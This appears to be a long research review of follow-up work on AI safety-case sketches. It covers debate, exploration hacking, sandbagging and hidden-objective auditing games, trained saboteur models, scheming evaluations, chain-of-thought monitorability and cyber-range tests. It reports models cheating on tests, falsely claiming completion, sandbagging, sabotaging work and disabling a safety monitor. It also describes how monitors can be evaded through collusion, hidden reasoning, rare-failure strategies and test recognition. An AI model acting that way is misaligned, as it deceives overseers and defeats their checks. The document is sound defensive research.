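In the comments on the June 2025 post, Barnes and Irving discussed how to run better experiments. Irving thought that most studies since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges and a test of whether debate produces the right answer with very high reliability. Many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing that requires many cheap, shallow debates, where obfuscation is probably least likely to appear.

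### Exploration hacking and unexploitable search

In its list, UK AISI asked researchers to train models to exploration hack and then look for ways to prevent it. In *Exploration Hacking* (April 2026), researchers created 14-billion-parameter model organisms that resisted reinforcement learning. They wanted the models to underperform in nontrivial ways, and only on a chosen benchmark when a particular trigger was present. This took careful design and many attempts.

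The models worked out their resistance in written reasoning, so a monitor that read it could catch them. The researchers regard models that hide this reasoning as the next step. They also trained the behaviour on purpose, so the study shows that a model can exploration hack but gives little evidence about whether normal training would produce one that does. They tested only one series of models, and a different training algorithm or a longer run might have overcome the resistance.

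This closely matches the item on UK AISI's list, but anyone worried about exploration hacking might think of the same experiment, so it is provisionally "unlinked".

Exploration hacking is harder to measure in a model that nobody has deliberately trained to do it. UK AISI suggests, among other things, taking many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best. If the best answer keeps improving with more attempts, exploring can produce better answers, and a more capable model that fails to find those improvements during training would look suspicious. But the trusted model may never find the strategies that the more capable model is avoiding.

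UK AISI also proposed a fairly clear experimental design for unexploitable search. Researchers would give a model a task and a hidden second objective, then test whether some form of training stops the model from pursuing the hidden objective while it does the task. The candidate training methods included maximum entropy training, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, and GFlowNets, which learn to sample answers in proportion to their quality instead of always choosing the best.

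The problem affects debate itself, because an honest prover could still hide information in its choice of smaller questions. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this problem and systematic human error among the areas where they wanted better protocols.

### Could honest AI researchers still get alignment wrong?

In May 2025, UK AISI warned that an AI doing research might be honest but mistaken. A year later, three of the debate sketch's four authors and Aleksandr Bowkis expanded on this warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). The paper assumes that the AI agents doing alignment research are not scheming, and argues that they could still convince a company that a dangerous successor is safe.

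In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps to produce an "overall safety assessment" of the next, which is an estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming. A safety case is one form this assessment could take. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors.

Some of this work, such as writing code or proving a theorem, is easy to check. The difficult parts are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an experiment on a model organism shows about a real model and combining many results that share assumptions.

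An overall assessment could be wildly overconfident even if every study behind it is sound on its own terms, because the studies might all depend on the same mistaken theory. In an invented example, ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss the model, the chance is at least 10%.

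Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so warn the model under test.
- Copies of the same model share the same blind spots.
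- Reviewers may have to rush through much more research.
- Some arguments about superintelligent systems may be beyond human understanding.

These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured their combined effect. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure. They are weaker evidence about undetected errors, because someone had to detect these cases to count them. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

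Scientists usually correct mistakes through further work, as when other theorists checked the proof of the prover-estimator theorem and repaired it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this process, since a company might deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices an error.

They see two ways to train agents for the fuzzy tasks. One is to train on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of this going wrong. A DeepMind model from around 2022 had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after some training on poetry it readily wrote racist poems. Irving agreed with his interviewer that more capable models might generalise better, but he didn't want to rely on that.

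The other way is to improve human supervision with a method such as debate. Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical of existing protocols because some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgement, and the protocols have no satisfactory way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

Prover-estimator debate partly meets the second objection, because Bob can state how the answers within a round depend on each other. But the computation required grows too quickly for him to do this with a large body of research. The stability condition allows for the worst possible correlations, so extra studies help less than one might expect. Even if all 60 drug studies agreed, s would fall only from 4 to 2.

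A model that passed all the tests in the debate sketch could answer most individual questions correctly and still give a poor overall judgement about whether its successor was safe. This weakens the sketch as a route to automated alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to test how serious the problem is. In one, a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team tries to find them with AI help. In another, agents try to continue completed research projects from the original notes, so researchers can compare the agents' conclusions with known results. They also suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety cases in other fields, where engineers already map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

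Resolution's emphasis on automating theory partly avoids the objection, but someone still has to do the fuzzy task of deciding whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real model.

Bowkis and colleagues do not cite the debate sketch or the prover-estimator paper. The people are mostly the same, but the paper counts as "unlinked" because their question is new and the growing use of AI agents in research would explain it as well as the sketch would.

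### Results and grades

| Open problem | Result | Authors' earlier work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments, in theory | New protocol, June 2025 | A related protocol in 2024 | Relabelled |
| Details of the new protocol | Corrected theorem, July 2026 | None on debate cited for the three new authors | Unlinked |
| Making unstable arguments stable | Partial result for independent evidence, June 2025 | Same as for the protocol | Relabelled |
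| Whether debate training works | Small models failed to learn, 2026 (Guan and Hou) | None on debate cited | Unlinked |
| Model organisms of exploration hacking | Models that resist training, April 2026 (*Exploration Hacking*) | Not established | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Combining correlated evidence (not on the original list) | An argument that existing protocols fall short, May 2026 (Bowkis and colleagues) | Three authors wrote the debate sketch | Unlinked |

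Several problems from the list are missing from the table. It is still unclear whether obfuscated arguments arise between current AI models, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat stability in real debates, hidden information and systematic human error as open. The table also has nothing on a formal definition of honesty, on whether avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability, or on the design of human judging. These gaps are weak evidence that researchers have neglected the problems, because any Alignment Project grantees who took them up would have had only months to produce results.

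## Auditing exercises on deliberately flawed models

People can already run the game between a red team and a blue team described in Anthropic's interpretability sketch. Researchers have since run several such exercises, first with human auditors and then with AI systems in their place. The exercises are relevant to two of the named gaps, the realism of model organisms (gap 2) and the conditions for winning (gap 3).

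### The validation plan in the sketch

In Anthropic's sketch, the developer monitors the model's features while people use it and keeps two lists of concerning ones. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may appear in harmless conversations, so the developer only points them out to the user. If a feature of high concern appears, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, the developer ends the session immediately. If high-concern features appear more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

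This is useless if the features miss the reasoning that matters, so the plan includes four checks:

1. The developer studies three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of misaligned AI. Some of the worrying features have to be active every time one of these models misbehaves, and inactive in harmless situations. Switching them off has to stop the misbehaviour.
2. The developer estimates how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), and how many repetitions the interpretability method needs to learn a feature. Together these show how much of the training data the method must cover.
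3. The developer tests the features related to truth, which it will use to change what the model believes about its situation.
4. A red team builds a misaligned model, and a blue team runs the whole procedure on it.

The fourth check matters most because it is the only one that tests everything at once. Anthropic's control sketch relies on the same game with the same rules. The red team knows the blue team's methods but not which features the blue team is watching. It can build any model it likes, as long as it can explain how training might have produced it. For example, if the model reacts to one exact phrase, the red team could argue that an attacker slipped the phrase into the training data.

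Anthropic added this rule because a red team could otherwise plant a flaw so narrow that nobody would find it. But Anthropic conceded that people could interpret the rule in ways that heavily favour one side.

Most of these elements already existed when Anthropic published the sketch in November 2024. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, about models with backdoors that survived safety training. By April, Anthropic had reported that simple probes could detect such models. In May, Joshua Clymer and two co-authors published *Poser*, for which they trained 648 models to be either benign or malicious and tested ways to tell them apart. The sketch uses sleeper agents as its example of a misaligned model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites several of these earlier studies, and anyone who knew them could have thought of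 an auditing game without reading a safety case.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The first of the later exercises, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, appeared in March 2025, four months after the sketch. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek reward in ways its developers would not want, and to hide this objective. Four teams of people who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

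That is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, so their success is little evidence that auditors would find other flaws. The red team also supplied no models without a planted flaw, so nobody could measure how often the auditors would have reported a flaw that wasn't there. Auditors who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so the researchers would have needed a new team to test whether a better tool would have helped the fourth.

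Roger Grosse, who wrote the sketch, and the audit team knew each other's work. He had published *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* in October 2024 with a group that included Hubinger and Samuel Bowman, who both later worked on the audit. The sketch takes its list of threats from that paper. But researchers who ran later games say they followed Marks and colleagues and do not mention the sketch. Four months is also a short time to plan, build and run a blind exercise, so the audit may already have been under way when the sketch appeared. The audit is therefore provisionally classed as "unlinked".

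### The sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, used the same method to study whether testers can tell when a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming (gap 12). A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one kind of test, and a password restored their full performance, which proved that they had the ability and were not using it. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of these odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to try to provoke false accusations.

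The blue team, also three or four people, had 160 hours of staff time to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models.

Taylor and colleagues fixed the win conditions in advance, unlike Anthropic in its sketch. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any benign model was. It also had to back each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

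The blue team lost badly, having classified only one of the five models correctly by the end of the first phase. It was more than 90% confident that all three benign models were sandbagging, and the only model it recommended for deployment was one of the two sandbaggers. One of the benign models was a copy of the small model that the blue team was using as its trusted comparison, disguised as a larger model. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size, so it found the model's ordinary failures suspicious.

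In the second phase, the blue team caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one benign model, but it also cleared the other sandbagger and got only two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues call this worse than chance, but with only five models, guessing by coin flip would get two or fewer right half the time.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, by hand and with AI tools | Found nothing suspicious about one sandbagger and raised many false alarms |
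| Changing the prompt | Improved some benign models as much as the sandbaggers |
| Probes for deception | Correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but harmless habits also set them off |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but sometimes improved benign models too |
| Training on a different test | Worked on the model that sandbagged widely but not on the one that sandbagged on a single test |
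| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement |
| Adding noise to the model's weights (after the game) | Small, inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Some suspicious features, but no clear verdict |

Training on a single correct answer clearly worked best. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking test, the only one where the second sandbagger deliberately underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points. They think this would have persuaded the blue team that the model was sandbagging.

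The method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training raised one benign model's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points, and a tester who saw such a gain couldn't tell whether the model had been sandbagging or just needed practice. But a developer who only wants to measure the model's abilities accurately doesn't need to know which. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tests themselves before measuring dangerous abilities. For the longer term, they want research on whether a model could resist this training and on more reliable ways to detect sandbagging.

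Anthropic's sketch had already listed almost the same step among its basic precautions, which included fine-tuning the model on each test wherever possible. The sketch assumed that this would help, and the game provides evidence that it does. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model that underperforms because of a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, also have no correct answer to train on.

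The results for sparse autoencoders are less favorable to the sketch, which depends on this interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Both sandbaggers had active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But when the researchers ran the original, unaltered model on the same tests, its most active feature was about refusing an unethical request, although it hadn't refused anything. A developer who ended every session in which a feature like that was active would end many harmless ones. Anthropic had raised this concern, noting that a feature for harmful plans might respond to a story about Voldemort.

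Taylor and colleagues do not cite Anthropic's sketch. They cite the scheming sketch by Balesni and colleagues only in a list of papers on scheming, and they say that Marks and colleagues inspired the game. They also thank Geoffrey Irving for comments. The exercise is therefore "unlinked", even though several of the people involved worked near those writing safety cases at UK AISI.

### Replacing the auditors with AI

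Auditing games with human auditors are too slow and expensive to repeat often. In July 2025 Anthropic tried AI auditors instead, which can repeat an audit from the same starting point any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three of them.

One agent solved the hidden-objective game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A second agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of the 10 behaviours that Anthropic had planted, but a person still had to read the many transcripts it produced.

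The 42% may be too high. Anthropic used the hidden-objective model both to develop the agent and to test it, so the agent may have become good at auditing that model in particular. The sketch had predicted this problem for human blue teams.

*AuditBench* has a much larger set of targets: 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train in each behaviour and two more to discourage confessions, and made one model for each combination. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

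With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by using a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Interpretability tools did worse, and on average helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. In one of their better cases, the agent spotted hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, up from 1, but with three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15.

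In the hidden-objective game, by contrast, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agent's success. A tool's usefulness seems to depend heavily on the game, so a developer choosing its own game for a safety case might unintentionally pick one that suits its favourite method.

Results also depend on who is using the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never used it. In another case, the interpretability tool picked out features about the format of programming tests, which was close to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A blue team's loss is therefore not necessarily evidence against the method it used.

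The most useful result for the sketch is that the agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the auditor and the 14 behaviours were the same and only the training method differed. If two artificial ways of producing a flaw can differ this much, a flaw that arises by accident could be easier or harder to find than either, and no one knows which. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are easier to audit than real ones, because this sort of training changes only a small and readable part of a model. Gap 2, on realistic model organisms, therefore remains open, but the measured difference between training methods shows why it matters.

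### Saboteurs inside Anthropic

Anthropic uses its current models to help build the next ones, so a hostile model could do damage long before release. The company's pilot report on this risk cited its audits of new models as evidence that the models were not sabotaging its work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those audits were reliable enough to support that claim.

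Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. The saboteurs deleted data and broke code, but had not been trained to hide it. In one transcript, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, and did so by disabling the parts that detected misaligned behaviour. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to reach a verdict.

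He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that the saboteurs were saboteurs, and he put the probability below 50% for the benign models. The agent alone identified only one saboteur. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of transcripts, because even the benign models in the game misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases.

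This is the best result any blue team achieved, but the game was probably the easiest. Treutlein and colleagues say that models trained to hide their intentions, or to make sabotage look like honest mistakes, would be harder to catch. They present the exercise as a check on the pilot risk report and do not mention the sketch, so it counts as "unlinked".

### Changing what the model believes

A model might also pass an audit because it realises it is being audited. To address this, Anthropic's sketch proposes that the developer give the model two versions of each test. One begins with a statement that this is an unmonitored conversation with a real person, and the other with a statement that it is a test before release. The developer then steers the model's truth-related features (artificially raises or lowers their activity) so that it acts as if it believes the statement. A higher score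 in the "unmonitored" version would suggest sandbagging. If the model takes opportunities to cause harm only in that version, it is probably faking its good behaviour in tests.

Taylor and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report the company published with the model) among their evidence that leading models can recognise a test and behave differently in one. In its private reasoning, one of the saboteurs in the game at Anthropic questioned whether a request was real and noted that refusing might earn it trust, and more freedom for actual sabotage later. It then refused. The auditors could read that reasoning, but a more careful saboteur might not write it down.

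It is less clear whether steering would solve this. Anthropic feared that steering might put a model into such an unusual state that it would detect something was wrong or behave oddly. *AuditBench* provides some support for this concern. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

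Steering a model toward honesty differs from steering its belief about whether it is being tested, but a developer using the sketch's method could make the same mistake of treating a side effect of steering as evidence of the model's underlying tendencies. An obvious control would be to apply the same steering to a model known to be harmless.

The closest follow-up to the idea is *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), by Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among studies that use model organisms, here a model that is aware of being evaluated. Testing steering on such a model is sensible because the researchers know in advance how it should behave once it stops believing it is being tested. Marks also led the hidden-objective audit and advised on the sandbagging game, so his involvement connects these studies more visibly than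 the sketch does.

### Has anyone settled what counts as winning?

Of these exercises, the one by Taylor and colleagues came closest to what a safety case needs, because it set numerical thresholds beforehand and penalised false accusations. The thresholds made the game easy to score, but the researchers did not derive them from a level of risk that a developer could accept. The thresholds may also have distorted the answers, since the researchers suspect that the blue team exaggerated its confidence to improve its chances of winning. Taylor and colleagues say that such games are useful for revealing weaknesses but cannot provide a reliable safety case.

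The win condition in *AuditBench* is more lenient. The agent makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if an AI judge decides that any of them is right. Every model in the set has a hidden behaviour. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether there was anything to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the original model had quirks of its own, so an agent might report a genuine problem and get no credit.

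AI auditors help with part of the problem of setting win conditions. They turn a single win or loss into a success rate, which a developer could compare with a required minimum. Someone still has to choose that minimum, and testing against a demanding one would take many models. A procedure that catches half of all saboteurs has a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. To be 95% confident that a procedure misses fewer than one in 100, a blue team would have to catch about 300 in a row. Even this assumes that the 300 are a fair sample of the misaligned models that training might produce, so win conditions can't be settled until there is progress on making the test models realistic.

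These exercises also leave open how to score a blue team that loses once and then improves. The sandbagging game had two phases, but both used the same five models. A fairer test would give the improved blue team new models from a red team that had studied the improvements.

| Exercise | Named gaps | Connection to a sketch | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective audit, March 2025 | 2, 3 | Same company, four months later | Unlinked (provisional) |
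| Anthropic's auditing agents, July 2025 | 3 | None stated; builds on the hidden-objective audit | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Steering evaluation-aware models, 2025 | 12 | Similar idea | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Sandbagging game, December 2025 (Taylor and colleagues) | 3, 12 | Cites the scheming sketch in a list of related work | Unlinked |
| Overt saboteurs, January 2026 (Treutlein and colleagues) | 3 | None stated; tests a claim in a company risk report | Unlinked |
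| *AuditBench*, February 2026 (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 2, 3 | None stated | Unlinked |

These grades may well understate the sketch's influence. Anthropic said it wrote the sketches partly to set research priorities, and its staff then spent more than a year on the kind of game that the interpretability sketch depends on. But Anthropic was already building sleeper agents and trying to detect them before the sketch existed, and would have had good reason to continue without it.

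## Evaluations of what models can and will do

The auditing exercises tested whether people could find planted flaws, which the models in safety cases usually don't have. Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. AISI and the larger AI companies were already running evaluations when the first sketches came out, so a sketch deserves credit only if it changed what the tests measured or what counted as a pass.

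### Whether a model can scheme

Balesni and colleagues gave developers three main ways to argue that scheming won't lead to disaster. Developers can argue that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming even if nobody tried to stop it, or that the restrictions around it are strong enough to stop it. Two supporting arguments about the model's goals are that tests would catch a scheming model before its release, or that training is unlikely to have produced one.

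The ability in question is fairly basic. A model has to realise that somebody with opposing goals can interfere with its own, and then either play along for now, get around the oversight or try to change the other side's goals.

Gaps 10 to 12 affect both arguments from inability. They concern whether tests are realistic, cover every dangerous ability and elicit a model's full abilities. Coverage doesn't have to be complete if failure on existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.

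To counter sandbagging, Balesni and colleagues mainly suggest training the model on good solutions to very similar tasks, the method that later worked best for Taylor and colleagues in their auditing game. This training can lead testers to underestimate a model even if the model doesn't resist it. For example, if a model is best at physics problems when it writes a simulation, but all the training examples use algebra, the training will push it towards its weaker method.

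In their invented example, both arguments from inability fail. A company wants an AI agent to build training datasets for its business partners. The agent can do six to eight hours of an engineer's work without help. It could also hide an attack in the data, for instance by replacing some of the payment addresses on invoices with one it controls. It does well on most tests of its ability to scheme visibly, so the company can't claim it is unable to scheme. When testers tell it to carry out the attack, it succeeds about half the time, so the company can't claim it is unable to cause harm either.

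That leaves the restrictions. A red team defeats the first two monitoring systems. A weaker AI model misses subtle attacks, and a copy of the agent's own model colludes with the agent through patterns in code comments. The third system adds probes that read the agent's internal activity. It misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 1.5%

Half of the attacks that get through fail because of the agent's own mistakes, so an attempted attack succeeds about 0.75% of the time. A judge accepts this level of risk. But the red team was not allowed to train the agent to evade the probes, because the blue team would then have had little chance of winning. The 0.75% estimate therefore depends on a separate test of whether the probes would still work on a real schemer.

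Google DeepMind based its 2025 safety case on what the model is unable to do. Phuong and colleagues wrote five tests of stealth, a model's ability to get around oversight, and eleven of situational awareness, its ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. In one stealth test the model plays a customer-support agent that can close more tickets by breaking company rules, as long as an overseer doesn't notice. The awareness tests often require the model to realise that it can give itself more freedom, for example by editing a configuration file.

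The argument has two premises. The first is that a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it does badly on the tests. The developer only has to rule out one ability, which makes the case easier to defend as models improve unevenly.

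Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports results for a stronger version of the model. Deep Think solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. The company left out a fifth stealth test because earlier models had solved it, so 2 out of 5 is probably the fairer score. Deep Think matched human performance on one stealth test and came close on another. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for concern, but did not say how many solved tests would have changed that conclusion.

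*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives a less favorable assessment of the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters, which is that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They also noted that Google DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, so the gap on full elicitation (gap 12) remains open.

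The reviewers used two accidents to challenge the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

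CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls well short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, but a hostile model with the same access could presumably have caused it on purpose, and discovering this an hour later would have made little difference. The premise looks too strong for any model with access to such systems.

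The argument may not hold for long. The reviewers point out that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are trying to increase it.

### Whether it will

A developer that can't show its model is unable to scheme may instead want to argue that the model wouldn't. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing this with honeypots, which are fake opportunities for a misaligned model to pursue its hidden goals, for example by copying itself to another server.

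In the paper's worked example, a company runs 1,000 honeypots and the agent behaves well in 99.9% of them. But the paper also describes a "rare failure" strategy, in which a model takes only one good opportunity in 10,000. Such a model would get through all 1,000 honeypots about 90% of the time. If the company then ran it on a million real tasks that offered similar opportunities, the model would misbehave about 100 times.

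A model may also behave well because it recognises the honeypot. Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in September 2025, in a study of whether training could stop models from taking covert actions, such as withholding information a user would want. They taught two OpenAI models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. Across varied tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

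After the training, however, the models more often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Recognition is unlikely to explain all of a 30-fold reduction, but a safety case would need to show how much of the reduction would remain.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Gemini models have taken undesired actions while reasoning explicitly that their environment was artificial, typically because they thought the task was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Testers therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is and correct their results in one direction.

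One response is to make the tests look more like ordinary work. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two Gemini 3.0 models coding tasks that gave them a chance to commit sabotage. In one task, the model reviewed a series of changes to a codebase, including an upgrade to the AI model that a company used to detect scheming. A misaligned model that realised what the code was for would have a reason to reverse the upgrade. To simulate misalignment, the researchers sometimes gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models.

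Results like these are hard to interpret even if the model believes the scenario. A reader of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* noted that Gemini 3.1 reasoned about scheming more than its predecessors, and asked why. It might be better at spotting opportunities to scheme, less well aligned, or more willing to play along with a story. Each explanation would affect a safety case differently. Balesni and colleagues treat the probability that a model can scheme and the probability that it will as separate factors, but a behavioural test measures a mixture of the two.

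### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers could resolve some of this uncertainty by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Balesni and colleagues rely on this method in several places. If a monitor can read the reasoning, it can catch a model that plans to sandbag, or one that behaves well in a honeypot only because it suspects a trap.

They distinguished three levels of ability to scheme. At the first, the model can scheme only by writing its plan down where a monitor can easily see it. At the second, it can disguise the plan, for example in a code or behind false reasons. At the third, it can scheme without writing anything a monitor can read. They thought monitoring would be much harder to defend at the second level, and that a developer could not yet defend it at all at the third.

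Several papers in 2025 studied a related gap from Anthropic's sketches, whether a model's written reasoning is faithful (gap 5):

- In March, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor caught much more cheating on coding tasks when it could read a model's reasoning. But when they penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.
- Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether the models admitted using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time.
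- In July, a large group of researchers from companies, universities and government described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity and asked developers to track how well they could monitor it. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who both worked on the scheming sketch, were the lead authors.

The July paper sets a lower standard than full faithfulness. A model can give a wrong account of how it answered a quiz question without much danger, provided that the model can't plan something complicated and harmful without writing part of the plan down. The scheming sketch also needs only this weaker property. The low rate in the Anthropic study is therefore less damaging than it sounds, since using a hint takes little planning. The OpenAI result is more worrying, because ordinary training pressure could move a model from the first level to the second without anyone intending it.

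In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. AISI had published a report in May on how well oversight of AI systems holds up as their abilities advance, and how it could get worse. Any decline in monitorability affects several parts of the scheming sketch at once. The checks for sandbagging and for faked good behaviour may fail together if both depend on readable reasoning, even though they look like separate pieces of evidence in a diagram.

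### From hacking puzzles to whole networks

The template by Goemans and colleagues is simpler because it mostly leaves out the model's intentions. A developer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which nobody can test directly, and replaces it in three steps with narrower claims.

1. **From the claim to risk models.** A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, the AI helps a technically minded non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest attacks first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
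2. **From risk models to proxy tasks.** As proxy tasks, the template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The pass mark comes from the scores of people at different levels of skill.
3. **From proxy tasks to a claim of inability.** The model attempts the tasks alone, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants. If it can't raise the non-expert to the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer concludes that it doesn't provide dangerous help.

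The pass mark is one of the weaker parts of the argument. Setting it requires reliable scores from people without AI, and volunteers in a study may be less determined than real criminals. The choice of tasks is another weak part, since a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model fails. The developer may also fail to bring out the model's full abilities. For example, a government attacker could train it on a private collection of software flaws that the testers don't have.

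Goemans and colleagues also warn that scores on separate tasks may not combine into a measure of real ability. An attack on a company's network involves many steps, and a model that can do each of them might still fail to complete the sequence. A model might also do better on the whole attack than its separate scores suggest.

No test can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on the developer to notice them after release and withdraw the model if necessary. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Starting with the easiest attacks is also a questionable shortcut, because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for AI models.

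Google DeepMind's results for Deep Think illustrate how an inability argument weakens as models improve. The model solved 73 of 76 easy challenges and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. On a second set of tests, for skills such as staying hidden during an attack, it solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. The company concluded that Deep Think had not reached its critical thresholds for cyber attacks, although the model still met an early warning threshold. That conclusion rested almost entirely on the hard challenges, because the medium set could no longer distinguish Deep Think from a stronger model.

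AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a real attack. A range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long sequence of steps. Early in 2026, AISI reported testing seven language models on two ranges it had built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in 3 of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks.

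Three successes in ten attempts refute an inability argument for the range in question, because the argument claims that the model can't do something and even one success shows that it can. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and failures have no consequences, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

The 30% estimate comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker who made 33 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts, a developer would still have needed many more failures to demonstrate inability, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts will fail ten in a row about 6% of the time.

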